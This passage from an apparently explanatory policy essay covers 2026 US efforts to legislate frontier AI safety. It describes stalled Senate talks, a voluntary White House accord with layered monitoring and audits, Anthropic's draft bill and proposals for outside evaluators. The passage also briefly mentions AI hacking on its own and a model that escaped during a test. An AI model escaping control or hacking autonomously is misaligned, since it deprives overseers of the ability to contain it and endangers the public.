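The negotiators disagreed mainly about how far a law should go and who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Republicans generally wanted industry to play a larger role. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax, but he thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves and Congress could then write some of that approach into law.

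Leicht and Phillips-Robins warned in July that neither the government nor outside organisations were ready to evaluate models on a large scale before release. A law requiring immediate government testing would have depended on staff the government had not yet hired. This shortage is a reasonable argument for phasing in a testing requirement, and also for starting to hire.

Other causes had little to do with AI. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's online safety. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, pointed to the short calendar and other priorities. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that on 29 September both Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action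 before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The president was an obstacle throughout. In mid-September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June ban suggests that he was right about the power, at least in practice. But when the use of that power depends on one person's judgement, companies have little idea what to prepare for, and the public has little protection if that person thinks the danger is invented.

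Option value is a reason to delay when legislators can learn something by waiting. Very little of this delay was of that kind, because legislators learn hardly anything from a recess or a disagreement between committee members, and the senators knew no more about biological weapons after the summer than before it.

Two attempts to pass AI safety bills quickly also failed. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks it. In mid-September, the Republican John Kennedy tried this with the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). At the end of the month, the Democrat Mark Warner tried it with another AI safety bill, but a Republican objected. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*,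 2026). These failures show that some senators opposed the bills strongly enough to object, but not how the full Senate would have voted.

### The accord of 29 September

On the day Cruz and Klobuchar's deadlock became public, the White House announced an agreement with the industry. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

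1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody acts on the reports.

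On paper, parts of the accord go further than California's law, SB 53. The accord includes a requirement for outside audits, which legislators cut from SB 53 shortly before it passed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord created no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A company that dropped its auditor next year would face no fine, though it would face embarrassment and might anger the president.

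After the events of that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic already had reasons to accept outside evaluators. The developers most likely to need a rule are those that never signed the voluntary agreement, or that signed and later fall behind. The agreement can still help with them indirectly, because it gives courts and legislators a standard that the leading companies have publicly accepted as reasonable.

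On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers every ordinary chatbot, whether or not it outperforms the best humans. Anyone comparing later federal documents with older forecasts will have to distinguish the two meanings.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Leicht and Phillips-Robins had predicted that intelligence agencies would become the fallback if civilian ones were too weak, and worried about their secrecy. Trahan had wanted the Commerce Department to take charge so that the public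 could see what it did. Ball had also come to fear that the federal government would make decisions about frontier AI in private. Putting an intelligence chief in charge has advantages for biological threats, because publishing a test result can help an attacker, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the force is useful.

### After the midterms

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

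"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet in biology. The government might be able to show that a model gives good advice about pathogens, but it would seldom know that a particular person was about to use it. If judges read the word strictly, the government could use the power against an attack in progress but not earlier, when it could do the most good.

A month later, in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five elements for a federal law:

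- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Models would undergo testing, and companies would undergo audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
- Government and industry would pace the development of the most capable models.

The first three resemble what the companies had promised in September. The other two address the speed of AI development. Ball's worry about guessing applies more strongly to these, because a legislature would have to define self-improvement before anyone has seen the full version of it. Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI altogether, which he thought was neither feasible nor desirable. He said Anthropic had begun following parts of the framework voluntarily.

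Trump's tone softened somewhat that month. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He has moved considerably from "hoax", but he is probably still further from signing a bill like Thune's, with its power to block a release.

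The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections gives them more influence over what Congress considers next. Before the election, Lieu had privately proposed that the party create a bipartisan select committee on AI if it won back the House. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader there, had pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029, with a two-thirds vote in both chambers needed to override him. A law will therefore face much the same obstacles in the new Congress, unless the negotiators settle their dispute over testing or another incident changes Republicans' minds.

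### Ball's forecast, eight months later

By 5 December 2026, about eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Congress had passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models. The federal government had produced a voluntary review, a short-lived ban, a voluntary accord and a task force. Its November policy on DNA screening binds recipients of federal research money, but it regulates laboratory purchases and places no requirements on AI developers.

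Someone who agrees with Ball could cite much of this record as support. He had predicted that policymakers would not stay indifferent, and officials reacted within weeks. Defenders used the early access to repair their software, and no catastrophe followed. In 2024 he estimated that policymakers might need 6 to 18 months. If that period is counted from Mythos, 18 months ends in October 2027.

A law can also quickly end up focused on the wrong risk. Between June and September, the main worry shifted from people using AI to hack to AI hacking on its own. A detailed statute written in response to Mythos might have done little about a model that escaped during a test. Ball could argue that a government that waited until September would have written a better law than one that rushed in June.

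Critics of delay can answer that the government waited until September and still did not write a rule. Ball's argument requires evidence to lead to concern, and concern to lead to a rule that works. The evidence raised concern within weeks, but efforts to write a rule then met an election, a dispute over testing and a president who opposed regulation. None of these obstacles depended on how good the evidence was. Wiener doubted in 2024 that Congress would act, and so far he has been right.

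The quick successes also came from features of software that biology lacks. Anthropic found the problem and chose to report it, and the companies at risk could confirm it and fix much of it before it caused harm. The developer of a dangerous biological model might also report it, but nobody could protect the population within 30 days.

Ball's defenders can fairly reply to this last point that he had already made an exception for biosecurity. The record of 2026 therefore counts more heavily against people who cite him to argue that Congress can leave everything until the danger is obvious. Ball, the heads of the leading AI companies and many biologists agreed on screening, yet private buyers still faced no federal requirement in December.
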